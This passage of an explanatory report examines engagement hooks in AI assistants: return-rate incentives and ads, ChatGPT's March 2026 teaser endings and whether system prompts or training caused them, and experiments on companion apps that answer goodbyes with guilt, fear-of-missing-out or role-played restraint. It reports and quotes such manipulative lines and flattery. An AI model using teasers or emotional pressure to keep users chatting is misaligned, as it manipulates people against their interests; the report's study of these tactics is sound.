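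Neither statement rules out choosing models by return rate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that return rates had become an important measure by April 2025. In October, after the statement about time spent, ChatGPT's head Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. That goal gave OpenAI a strong reason to care about return rates, but it doesn't prove that the company selected models for daily return, since attracting new users would also help meet it.

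### Hooks that work without adding time

Users can return more often without spending more time in total. Zhu and colleagues tested a new version of Ash on about 6,700 users for three weeks, while a similar number used the old version. The new version raised the share of users who came back the next day by 2.15 percentage points and the share who came back within a week by 2.60 points. Total active time didn't change significantly, and individual sessions were 19 percent shorter.

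Ash's users also expressed more positive emotions and reported more insights, and their complaints didn't increase, so a higher return rate can accompany a better product. But the training combined return rate with many other signals, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a company selected for return rate alone.

Daily return gives no direct credit for an ordinary teaser. If someone asks about an oven temperature and then replies "yes, tell me", they count as one active user that day, just as they would have without the second message. A hook aimed at the next day is different:

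| What the assistant does | Time spent today | Effect on tomorrow's return |
|---|---|---|
| Gives both oven settings and stops | Short | The user returns only for a new reason |
| Uses a teaser about the fan setting, then explains it | Longer | Little direct effect |
| Says "Come back tomorrow and I'll tell you the mistake most bakers make" | Short | Could rise |
| Omits the fan setting, so the cake is underbaked | Short | Could rise if the user asks what went wrong |

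A test that only checks for another visit would count the last case as a success, even though it involves no closing hook and perhaps no intent to bring the user back. If this happens often, the user may switch to another assistant, but a short test can end before then. Slingshot AI counts a return only after a gap of at least eight hours, which avoids mistaking a continuing session for a new one but doesn't separate satisfied users from those who return with an underbaked cake.

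Short tests can also miss improvements. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that people change what they ask as they learn what a model can do. If a new version is better only at a task that users rarely try, the improvement can't affect the results until users have had time to discover it. A cliffhanger can work the first time someone reads it, so a one-week test may favour it over a more useful change whose benefits take longer to appear.

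The same paper explains how a model can raise its average score by changing what people ask, without answering any request better. Closing offers such as "Want a shorter version?" could do this. Suppose users approve of 90 percent of replies to easy requests and 60 percent of replies to hard ones, and send equal numbers of each, so the average approval rate is 75 percent. If accepted offers double the number of easy requests, the average rises to 80 percent, even though the rate for each type is unchanged and some of the added requests may have been unnecessary. Comparing approval for each type of request, or counting completed tasks per person, would avoid mistaking this rise for a better assistant.

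### Who gains from an extra turn

The commercial incentives differ by plan. A subscriber pays a fixed price, so an extra turn adds computing costs and no immediate revenue. But OpenAI has a strong interest in keeping subscribers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that the rate at which subscribers leave "remains a challenge", and that ChatGPT missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. If subscriptions were the only source of revenue, the ideal customer would return often and get a quick answer each time.

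Advertising makes extra turns more valuable. OpenAI planned to put its first ads at the bottom of answers for users of its free and low-cost Go plans. Advertisers can pay per view or per click, according to OpenAI's help page, so another reply can bring in more revenue. Suppose an advertiser pays $20 per thousand views and one reply in five has an ad. An extra turn then brings in 0.4 cents on average, and is profitable if it costs less than that to compute. The real numbers may be very different, but ads can make a closing offer profitable even if the same offer would lose money on a plan without them.

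*ChatGPT Shows Ads* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $20 billion and estimates that the company spent more than $9 billion on computing. That spending covers far more than closing questions, so it doesn't show what one more reply costs. A short answer to "yes, tell me" probably costs little, while researching a topic or building a spreadsheet could cost much more. A company trying to save money would therefore have more reason to discourage large follow-up tasks than small talk.

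A longer conversation also gives the developer more examples to learn from and more information about what the user wants. OpenAI's ad system uses the context and intent of the current conversation, and can use the user's wider ChatGPT activity if ad personalisation is on. An open question about the user, such as "What are you baking, and who is it for?", could therefore help the system choose an ad, even if the answer has no bearing on the oven temperature. OpenAI says that it keeps conversations private from advertisers and that ads don't influence answers.

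The advertising business has grown since those promises. OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads* says that small and medium-sized businesses, which gained access to its ad-buying tool in May, now account for a material share of the business. Search Engine Land reports that OpenAI ranks user trust above user value, advertiser value and revenue. This ranking can protect users if a loss of trust is enough to stop a release, but it protects them less if the company measures revenue and how often users return every day and learns about damaged trust only when people leave.

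### The lawsuits of 2026

State governments have begun to make similar arguments in court. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on October 14, following one from Florida in June. In the October suits, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. They also cite its models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and dependency.

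These are allegations, and they concern flattery and emotional behaviour more than closing questions. To show that OpenAI selected for prolonging conversations, the states would need evidence about its decisions, such as which model versions it tested, how often each used hooks, and which results led to a release. Internal records of A/B tests would be much more useful than a collection of suspicious chats.

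A company could use its existing data to count each type of closing line in every version it has tested, then check whether versions with more teasers or offers tended to have higher return rates and whether it tended to release them. OpenAI has committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and this count would give it something specific to check.

A company could test whether the closing lines themselves bring people back by giving two groups the same model and automatically deleting unnecessary closing lines for one of them. It would need to keep clarifying questions and safety warnings, and follow both groups for at least a month. If people returned just as often without the closing lines, the company could remove them without losing users. If fewer people returned, it would still need to ask those who stayed away whether they had missed something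 useful.

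## System prompts and the ChatGPT teasers of March 2026

A company can also change how its assistant ends replies by editing the system prompt, without training a new model or running an A/B test. Such an edit is one explanation for the clickbait-like endings that ChatGPT users complained about in March 2026, and a small test published that month supports it. But OpenAI's release records suggest that the model changed too.

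### One behaviour, two possible causes

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it continues any given text. Editing the system prompt changes the text but not the weights, so adding a line such as "End with one useful next step" makes the model more likely to end with a follow-up offer.

How often an assistant makes offers therefore depends on both its weights and its prompt, and people using the app see only the combined result. Suppose an assistant ends 30 percent of its replies with an offer. Without the prompt, its training might produce offers in 70 percent of replies, if the prompt discourages them, or in only 5 percent, if the prompt encourages them.

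### The instruction attributed to GPT-5

In August 2025, a text that looked like GPT-5's system prompt appeared on GitHub and, a day later, on Reddit. Çıtak reported in *Reddit post claims GPT-5 system prompt leak* (2025) that OpenAI had not confirmed it was real. The copy in Dejan AI's *GPT-5 System Prompt* includes the line "Do not end with opt-in questions or hedging closers." It then bans seven phrases, including "would you like me to", "if you want, I can" and "shall I", but allows one necessary clarifying question.

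The leaked prompt may not be genuine. TechBriefly's *GPT 5 system prompt leak reveals new rules* (2025) reports that users of the forum Hacker News questioned whether anyone could reproduce it and suggested it might be a decoy. Models can also invent plausible instructions when people press them for the real ones.

If the text is genuine, it is indirect evidence about training, because OpenAI would have had little reason to ban seven phrases that GPT-5 rarely used. It would also mean that OpenAI was trying to suppress closing offers in August 2025, which doesn't fit the suspicion that the company added them on purpose to get more messages.

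Users have tried to write such a rule themselves. In TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'*, the writer first tried a setting whose description seemed to match the problem, but the offers continued. Adding "Do not ask follow-up questions" to the box for ChatGPT's traits didn't help either. The instruction "You should never end a response by asking a question" finally worked in a new chat.

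That is one person's experience, but it suggests that small differences in wording can matter a lot. The rule that worked is also cruder than the leaked one. Taken literally, it forbids ending with a clarifying question about the fan oven but allows a teaser that isn't a question, such as "If you want, I can tell you the mistake that ruins most converted recipes".

### The complaints and the release note

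By early March 2026, users were complaining about endings much like that one. AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Now Withholds Answers to Bait Users Into Follow-Up Prompts* (2026) describes a Reddit discussion from March 7 about a user who asked for cars that met certain requirements. ChatGPT gave a list, then offered to reveal "three even better cars". A second article from AI Productivity (2026) quotes "one strange trick" and a teaser about the "ONE THING DOCTORS ALMOST NEVER THINK TO CHECK". Both articles summarise complaints on Reddit, so they are evidence of what the teasers looked like but not of how common they were.

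Other people noticed an improvement that same week. In PCWorld's *ChatGPT quietly fixed its most annoying habit* (March 11, 2026), a writer who had returned to ChatGPT after several months was relieved that it no longer ended responses by asking, for example, whether they would "like to know more" about a piece of software. ChatGPT may have replaced some of its closing questions with teasers phrased as statements, or the writer may just have been using a different model or asking different kinds of questions.

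OpenAI announced a fix on March 16. According to its *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5.3 Instant would have a better tone in its follow-ups and use less "teaser-style phrasing". The entry's examples were "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". OpenAI didn't say what had caused the teasers, or whether it had changed the model, the system prompt or both.

The first of those examples closely resembles "if you want, I can", one of the phrases banned in the leaked prompt. If the leak was genuine, either OpenAI had dropped the ban by March or ChatGPT was not following it.

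### The test without a system prompt

*Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, responded to speculation that the teasers came from reinforcement learning. Its author, who was about to join the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sent questions to models through the API without a system prompt. If training had made the models produce teasers in general, some should have appeared in these responses too.

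The first part of the test used one question, "How can I rake my yard?", which was known to draw teasers often in ChatGPT. No teaser appeared in 450 API runs across GPT-5 models. If the true rate had been 2 percent, the chance of seeing none would have been about 1 in 9,000. The post doesn't give a percentage for the ChatGPT website, but if teasers were at all frequent there, the difference between the website and the API was real.

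The second part used a random selection of questions from AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions for comparing assistants. GPT-5-mini judged the replies from eight models:

| Model | Replies | Teasers | Follow-up offers | Only answered or asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 0% | 6.3% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 135 | 0% | 6.7% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | 126 | 0% | 19.0% | 78.6% |
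| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 0% | 16.4% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 0% | 18.2% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 0% | 16.7% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 0% | 57.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 201 | 0% | 70.6% | 27.4% |

The judge originally labelled three of the 864 replies as teasers. The author read them, decided the judge was wrong and reclassified them by hand, which brought the total to zero. The post doesn't mention a similar check for teasers the judge missed.

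The true rate could be above zero even though the count was 0 in 864. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no teasers is (1 − *p*)^864. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.35 percent, so this is the upper limit on the rate at 95 percent confidence. If the judge caught only half of all teasers, the limit doubles to about 0.7 percent. If its three original labels were right after all, the limit is about 0.9 percent.

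These limits apply to the eight models as a group. GPT-5.3-Chat, the version of GPT-5.3 Instant available through the API, gave only 126 of the replies, so its own rate on ordinary questions could be as high as 2.4 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 gave only 33, so its limit is almost 9 percent.

### Whether the model changed too

The author also argued from timing. The teasers seemed to appear in several ChatGPT models at once and later disappear from all of them at once. When the author asked about raking, ChatGPT still gave a teaser on March 16 but not on March 17. Separately trained models are unlikely to gain and lose a habit on the same day, but a company can edit their shared prompt in minutes. The author called this argument "pretty speculative" because it relied on when people had posted complaints and which models they had named.

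One of the four complaints linked in the post complicates the argument because it dates from February 8, judging by the time encoded in its ID number. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* date the release of GPT-5.3 Instant to March 3 and of GPT-5.4 Thinking to March 5. If the February complaint concerned the same behaviour, the teasers began before either model reached ChatGPT. A shared prompt could explain that, but so could training data that OpenAI used for more than one model.

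It is also unclear how many models the fix covered. OpenAI's note names only GPT-5.3 Instant. Razomua's *OpenAI removes "teasers" from ChatGPT's responses* says GPT-5.4's tone changed as well, but relies on another news site.

OpenAI's *Changelog*, which lists changes to the API, gives a reason to think that the fix included a new version of the model:

| Date in 2026 | Change in ChatGPT | Change in the API |
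|---|---|---|
| January 22 | New personality system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant | None listed |
| February 10 | GPT-5.2 Instant update | "gpt-5.2-chat-latest" points to the latest ChatGPT model |
| March 3 | GPT-5.3 Instant released | "gpt-5.3-chat-latest" released |
| March 16 | Fewer teasers in GPT-5.3 Instant | "gpt-5.3-chat-latest" points to the latest ChatGPT model |
| March 17 | Simpler menu for choosing a model | GPT-5.4 mini and nano released |

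OpenAI's changelog makes it less likely that a prompt edit alone removed the teasers. On March 16, OpenAI made the new version of the model available in the API the same day it updated ChatGPT, as it had done with a model update in February. It listed no API change in January, when it changed only the prompt. Developers write their own system prompts, so an edit to ChatGPT's prompt alone would have given OpenAI no reason to release a new version in the API. Two precedents don't prove much, though, and the new version may have contained unrelated improvements while a prompt edit removed the teasers.

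The same dates create a problem for the test. The post doesn't date its 450 runs of the raking question, but GPT-5.4 mini and nano reached the API on March 17, so the author must have collected those two models' 366 replies after the March 16 fix. If the author ran GPT-5.3-Chat at the same time, its replies came from the updated version. If the teasers were a trained habit that OpenAI removed on March 16, replies collected after that would also contain none.

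"No system prompt" may not be quite accurate either. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (August 2025), Willison reported that GPT-5 knew the current date when he used it through the API, even though he hadn't supplied it, and still knew it after he added his own system prompt. OpenAI was apparently adding some hidden text. If it was still doing so in March 2026, the test compared ChatGPT's prompt with a shorter one rather than with none.

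### How training can make a prompt more effective

The author acknowledged that training may have made the teasers easy to trigger. A low rate of teasers without a system prompt doesn't rule this out. Suppose that, without a system prompt, one model uses a teaser in 1 of every 1,000 replies and another in 1 of every 50,000. Both would most likely seem free of teasers in ordinary use, and even the first would have a 42 percent chance of producing none in 864 replies. Suppose also that the same instruction, perhaps to make endings more engaging, multiplies the odds of a teaser by 400 in each model. The first would then use teasers in about 29 percent of its replies and the second in 0.8 percent. The instruction triggers the teasers in both models, but the difference between their rates comes entirely from training.

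Training can also tie a behaviour to a particular prompt. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* discusses how this can happen when the training data uses a fixed system prompt. If OpenAI had rewarded engaging endings in conversations that began with ChatGPT's usual prompt, GPT-5.3 Instant might have learned to produce them mainly in ChatGPT. A test without that prompt would then miss the habit, even though reinforcement learning had produced it.

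OpenAI found a mixture of both causes when it investigated a more harmless habit. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which used a system prompt asking for playful language, accounted for 2.5 percent of replies but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per reply as the rest of ChatGPT. Someone looking only at those figures could reasonably have blamed the prompt.

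The prompt was only part of the cause. In training, OpenAI had used a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2 percent of the datasets its researchers checked, this reward tended to score replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than replies to the same task that didn't. The researchers also found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although OpenAI had applied the reward only with the prompt.

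The habit could then pass to later models, because OpenAI used some of the models' own replies as training examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone identified the cause. So when GPT-5.5 showed the habit in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the company added an instruction to suppress it.

Even if teasers began with a few lines in a system prompt, they could become a trained habit in the same way if a developer reused those conversations as training examples. One important difference is that the goblins did appear without the prompt. If the March teasers had also spread beyond the prompt, the LessWrong test should have had some chance of finding them, provided it used the models from before the fix.

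Fixing a behavior by editing the system prompt doesn't show that the prompt caused it, either. Willison's *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* reports that when OpenAI edited the prompt to curb GPT-4o's flattery, an employee, Aidan McLaughlin, blamed a system message with "unintended behavior effects" and said the company had found an antidote. The earlier prompt had told GPT-4o to adapt to the user's tone and preference. But OpenAI withdrew the model update days later, so the prompt was probably not the whole cause.

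### The offers that remained

The LessWrong test provides stronger evidence about follow-up offers, and it suggests that they come from training. Without a system prompt from the author, GPT-5.4 mini made an offer in 70.6 percent of its replies and GPT-5.4 nano in 57.0 percent. ChatGPT's system prompt can't explain these offers, because the replies didn't come from ChatGPT. Unless OpenAI's hidden API text included an instruction to make offers, they came from some stage of training. The test can't show which stage, since example answers, preference labels and rewards could each have produced them.

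GPT-5.3-Chat made offers in only 19.0 percent of its replies, so models from the same company can differ widely. The three Claude models ranged from 16.4 to 18.2 percent, but there were too few replies to rank them. Some replies fall into neither of the last two columns, including 31 percent of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the post doesn't describe them. If some ended with a general invitation such as "let me know if you have questions", the models encouraged another message more often than the table shows.

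OpenAI counted "If you want…" as teaser-style phrasing, but the same words can introduce a clear offer, such as an offer to convert a recipe. A judge with a narrow definition of bait could therefore count some of the endings that annoyed ChatGPT users as ordinary offers.

OpenAI continued to reduce such endings after March. On May 5 it replaced GPT-5.3 Instant with a model that "asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions", according to its announcement, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) adds that the change applied to casual requests for advice. OpenAI gave no figures for the reduction in questions, although the announcement reported a 52.5 percent drop in false claims on high-stakes questions.

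GPT-6 came to ChatGPT in October. OpenAI's launch note describes interactive visuals and faster answers but doesn't mention follow-up questions. An October 29 update made replies more concise and less flattering for free users, but its listing in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* doesn't mention offers or teasers. Shorter replies may have less room for closing lines, but neither announcement shows whether GPT-6 uses fewer of them.

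Some invitations to continue also appear outside the reply. Since October 9, Codex has been able to suggest the user's next message in the text box, and the user can press Tab to accept it. OpenAI turned this on by default for the subscribers testing it. The suggestion may save typing, but an instruction never to end a reply with a question may not affect it.

### Separating the prompt from the training

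To find out what caused the March teasers, OpenAI could test the GPT-5.3 Instant versions from before and after March 16 with each of the ChatGPT system prompts from before and after that date, and with no system prompt. The most important tests would be those that add the suspected prompt, because the LessWrong test never did this to see whether teasers appeared.

| Where teasers appear | Most likely explanation |
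|---|---|
| In both model versions, but only with the old prompt | The old prompt was enough to cause them |
| Only in the old version, whichever prompt it gets | Training caused them, and the new version fixed them |
| Only in the old version with the old prompt | The prompt triggered a tendency that came from training |
| In neither version with either prompt | Something else in the app, such as memory, may have played a part |

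Each combination should get the same questions, including the one about raking and a broader set. About 300 replies per combination would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between teaser rates of 5 percent and 1 percent. People should rate a sample of replies, including endings the judge passed as well as those it flagged, without knowing which model or prompt produced each one.

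Running the old prompt on models from other companies would help interpret the first result in the table. If Claude and Gemini also started using teasers, the instruction probably works on almost any capable model. If only OpenAI's models did, something in their training probably made them more responsive to it.

OpenAI could go further by testing saved copies of GPT-5.3 Instant from different points in training, as it did for the goblins. If the old prompt produced no teasers before reinforcement learning but many afterwards, that stage would be the likely source. Outsiders can't run this experiment because they have neither the saved copies nor a confirmed version of the prompt. They can still give current models instructions such as "suggest a next step" or "keep the conversation going" and measure how often each instruction leads to teasers. This would show how little an operator needs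 to write to get teasers, though it wouldn't settle what happened in March.

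## How much the moves lengthen conversations

In the best experiment on farewell hooks, the strongest hook kept people chatting about 80 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye did. Results for milder moves, such as suggested questions and fun facts, range from no visible effect to three times as many messages. The most informative test for general assistants would remove the closing moves for a random half of users, but no company appears to have published such a test.

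### Why people respond

Teasers rely on curiosity, which the psychologist George Loewenstein described in 1994 as a response to an information gap, the distance between what people know and what they want to know. If an assistant tells a cook "350 °F" and then adds "One small detail ruins most converted recipes," the teaser creates a gap where the answer had left none, and the easiest way for the cook to close it is to reply.

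Manners can also lengthen conversations, because many people are as polite to chatbots as they are to other people. Between people, it is rude to ignore a question. Goodbyes can be slow too. In Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School says that people might say goodbye "like 10 times before leaving".

*Let's Get Personal* (Bowden and Walker, 2023) cites research on conversations between pairs of people, which found that people liked their partners more if those partners asked more follow-up questions. This finding doesn't show that the questions made conversations longer. A stock closing line such as "Anything else?" may not earn the same goodwill, because it doesn't show that the asker was listening, as a good follow-up question does.

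### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

The main evidence on farewell hooks comes from De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first measured how often people say goodbye to chatbots by searching three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye" and "gtg". At least one appeared in 23.2 percent of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, 11.5 percent with the wellness app Flourish, and 11.8 percent in an earlier experiment on loneliness. The rate passed 50 percent in very long conversations, but their method may explain part of that rise, because a longer conversation has more places for a farewell word to appear.

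For the audit, GPT-4o played the user on six popular companion apps. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers did this 200 times per app and sorted the replies by hand. The abstract calls these "1,200 real farewells", although the user was simulated and only the apps' replies were real.

PolyBuzz responded to farewells with a manipulative message 59 percent of the time, Talkie 57 percent, Replika 31 percent, Character.ai 26.5 percent and Chai 13.5 percent. Flourish never did. The widely quoted figure of 37 percent is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31 percent. Chai had the lowest rate of the five even though its developer has trained reward models on whether users keep talking, so that kind of reward doesn't necessarily produce many such messages.

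The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics:

| Tactic | Example | Times used in 1,000 farewells on the five apps |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 128 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 79 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 74 |
| Fear of missing out | Mentions a selfie and asks if the user wants to see it | 58 |
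| Physical or coercive restraint | Grabs the user's arm in role-play and says, "No, you're not going" | 50 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Continues as if the user hadn't said it | 12 |

Some replies used more than one tactic. The two raters agreed almost perfectly, but the categories range from "You're leaving already?", which a friend might well say, to grabbing someone's arm, which very few friends would do. Premature exit and pressure to respond make up about half of the labels, so the 37 percent includes many fairly mild lines.

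### What "14 times" is a multiple of

De Freitas and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments, meaning they published their analysis plans beforehand. The abstract gives 3,300 US adults, though the final samples add up to 3,458.

In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion chatbot based on GPT-4. The software then told them to say goodbye, and Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five hooks. People could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes. They earned a little extra for staying, but the researchers didn't tell them this in advance.

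| Jessie's reply | Messages the user sent afterwards | Words written | Seconds spent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 2.5 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 17.4 | 98 | 43 |
| Coercive restraint | 1.59 | 16.1 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 13.8 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 10.5 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 9.9 | 42 | 70 |

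The last column comes from a separate experiment with different people.

The paper's "up to 14x" comes from the fear-of-missing-out hook, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People sent an average of 3.60 messages after this hook, compared with 0.23 after a neutral goodbye. The increase of 3.37 messages is 14.7 times the neutral figure. The multiple is so large because most people in the neutral group sent nothing more. The hook also added 82 seconds, which lengthened the whole session, including the first 15 minutes, by 9 percent. The other hooks lengthened it by 3 to 5 percent.

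The effect on an app's average session would be smaller still. If 23 percent of conversations contain a goodbye and 37 percent of goodbyes get a hook in reply, hooks affect about 9 percent of conversations. Even if every hook were as effective as the best one, the average 15-minute session would grow by less than 1 percent, and the average five-minute session by about 2 percent. These estimates combine data from different apps with an experiment that had a ten-minute limit, so they don't account for a hook that leads to another hour of chat. But they show that an app can use farewell hooks often without changing its average session length much.

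### Curiosity, anger and second goodbyes

After the chat, participants rated how much curiosity, anger, guilt and enjoyment they had felt on reading Jessie's reply. The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of each hook's effect came from each feeling. Curiosity helped explain the extra time, messages and words after the fear-of-missing-out hook. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five hooks, but not the extra time, perhaps because angry people wrote a quick complaint and left. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the increase.

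The second experiment repeated the comparison between the neutral goodbye and the fear-of-missing-out hook with 1,160 people. After a 15-minute chat, the hook raised curiosity from 52 to 68 out of 100, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. This is good evidence that the hook makes people curious without making the chat more fun. It is less certain that curiosity kept them there, because the researchers randomised the hook and not curiosity itself. People also gave their ratings after leaving, so those who had stayed might have inferred that they were curious.

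The messages support the explanation, though. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant sent at least one more message. After the fear-of-missing-out hook, every participant in the sample showed curiosity, with replies such as "Sure what is it?" After the premature exit hook, only 11 percent did, and 55 percent replied politely. Across all five hooks, 75 percent repeated that they were leaving. Much of the extra engagement was therefore participants saying goodbye again, especially after the hooks that drew about one message on average.

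Some people were considerate. When Jessie pleaded, one participant replied, "You have been more than enough." Another, whom Jessie had just grabbed by the arm, offered to talk again after eight that evening. Others were less patient, and one answered "weirdo...".

### What the hooks cost the company

In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app and said how they would react. Coercive restraint and emotional neglect drew the worst reactions. The intention to stop using the app rose from 46 to 74 with coercive restraint and to 70 with emotional neglect, and the intention to criticise it to others rose from 35 to 67 and 62, respectively. Participants were also more likely to think the company deserved a lawsuit. Pressure to respond had smaller negative effects, and premature exit had almost none.

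The fear-of-missing-out hook did not significantly worsen any of these measures, although people did recognise it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. In the Harvard Gazette, De Freitas advises companies to reconsider these tactics, or "consider maybe only using some of them rather than others". A company that looked only at these results would keep the fear-of-missing-out hook, which had the largest effect and the smallest downside.

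The teaser may still have drawbacks, however. The neutral reply in this experiment was "Okay. That's all for now", which is much colder than the goodbye Jessie used in the first one, so the comparison may have made the hooks look better than they are. Participants also never learned what the "one more thing" was. They might have been annoyed if it turned out to be trivial, especially if this happened repeatedly. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to engage out of curiosity, which suggests the hook could weaken as users learn to recognise it.

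### How far this applies to general assistants

De Freitas and colleagues chose companion apps over assistants such as ChatGPT because the apps sell an ongoing emotional relationship. Their results for emotional neglect and restraint are probably weak evidence about ordinary assistants, since a message like "I exist solely for you" would confuse someone who had only asked to convert an oven temperature.

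The fear-of-missing-out hook is more likely to carry over, since it doesn't seem to depend on a relationship. In the second experiment, it worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15. It is also nearly the same as the oven teaser, except that the hint comes after the goodbye.

But the researchers paid participants to chat and told them when to say goodbye. The participants had no task to get back to, unlike someone who is baking a cake. Many people also close an assistant without a farewell, which gives it no chance to use a farewell hook. Ordinary teasers can appear after any answer, several times in one session, so they could have more total effect than farewell hooks even if each one is weaker.

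### Why longer romantic chats don't show cause

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* provides evidence from real use, mostly of ChatGPT. Its finding that conversations last more than twice as long after a message of romantic interest comes from this regression:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message expresses romantic interest, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

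Because the outcome is a logarithm, exp(β₁) is the ratio of the remaining lengths. A value of 2 means that about twice as many messages remain after a romantic message as after any other message at the same relative position.

A message's relative position doesn't account for the total length of the conversation. Halfway through a chat of 20 messages, 10 remain, while halfway through a chat of 200, 100 remain. So the regression mainly shows that romantic messages occur in longer conversations, and it can't separate what came before a romantic message from what that message caused.

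Suppose people never express romantic interest until they have exchanged 50 messages, and expressing it has no effect on how long they continue. Romance would appear in the 200-message chat and never in the 20-message one, so the regression would still associate it with a much longer remaining conversation. The same would happen if lonely people wrote more romantic messages and also stayed longer for other reasons.

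The sample adds to the uncertainty because all 19 users had reported psychological harm, and one of them accounts for 31 percent of the 391,562 messages. The labels are a smaller concern. In a check of 20 messages per label, the AI annotator agreed with the human majority on 19 messages for the chatbot's romantic interest and 16 for the user's.

A better analysis would compare conversations by the same person at the same message number, say the 60th, and see whether those with a romantic message at that point lasted longer. This would remove the problem with total length, but the person's mood that day could still affect both whether a romantic message appeared and how long the conversation lasted. Random assignment would solve this, and it needn't expose anyone to more romantic messages. The researchers recommend that general-purpose chatbots stop expressing romantic interest. A company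 that first applied this rule to a random half of its users could measure how much the messages had prolonged conversations.

### Tests of suggestions, facts and questions

Several experiments have added milder moves to a chatbot. Laban, Canny and Hearst (2021), in *What's The Latest?*, randomly assigned 56 paid participants to three versions of a news chatbot. The first suggested three clickable questions, chosen to avoid information the reader had already seen, and participants exchanged an average of 24.9 messages per news story. The second suggested random questions that the selection method would have rejected, and the average was 15.3. The third suggested no questions, and the average was 8.1. The difference between the first two versions wasn't statistically significant, but both clearly led to longer conversations than the third.

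Participants asked slightly fewer questions of their own when they had suggestions, but that difference wasn't significant either. Most of the increase in messages came from clicks on the suggestions. Everyone read for eight minutes, so the suggestions tripled the number of messages without adding any time, and a company would see the effect only if it measured sessions in turns rather than minutes. The chatbot also answered suggested questions faster because it had prepared the answers, which may account for a small part of the increase.

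The extra messages seem to have been useful. On a 7-point scale from frustrating to satisfying, participants rated the version with the best suggestions 5.0 and the version without suggestions 4.0. Several people who got no suggestions wanted to know what they could ask. Suggestions may help less with a current assistant, since it can answer almost anything and many users already know it well.

In *Quality Over Clicks*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write clickable follow-up questions for Alibaba International's shopping assistant. They rewarded suggestions that were factually sound, that the assistant could answer, and that added something to the customer's request. They did not reward clicks directly, because a useless suggestion can still attract them. In a live online test, the model increased chat interactions by 6.81 percent and orders by 8.47 percent compared with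 an earlier suggestion model.

Both groups in that comparison had suggestions, so the result shows the value of better suggestions, not the effect of having them. The interaction count also adds up messages from all users, so it can rise because more people start a chat, even if no conversation gets longer. The orders are a better sign that the suggestions helped people find what they wanted, though a shop may also profit from purchases that customers later regret.

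Voice assistants have produced mixed results:

- **Interesting facts:** *Leveraging Interesting Facts to Enhance User Engagement with Conversational Interfaces* (2024) compared 150 conversations that included them with 300 that didn't. Conversations with facts were 37 percent longer, and users rated them 40 percent higher.
- **Playful questions:** Bowden and Walker added "would you rather" and hypothetical questions to Athena, a chatbot for Amazon's Alexa. Both conversation length and ratings rose significantly.
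- **More small talk:** *Alquist 2.0* (2020) tested another Alexa chatbot with either three or eight introductory topics, such as pets and holiday plans. The developers expected the longer introduction to produce longer conversations, but the two versions had nearly identical results.

Athena's users had come to chat, and Amazon's competition set a goal of conversations longer than 20 minutes, so users may have welcomed an extra question. The Alquist result shows that asking more questions doesn't always lengthen a conversation. People may have spent time on the introduction that they would otherwise have spent on later topics.

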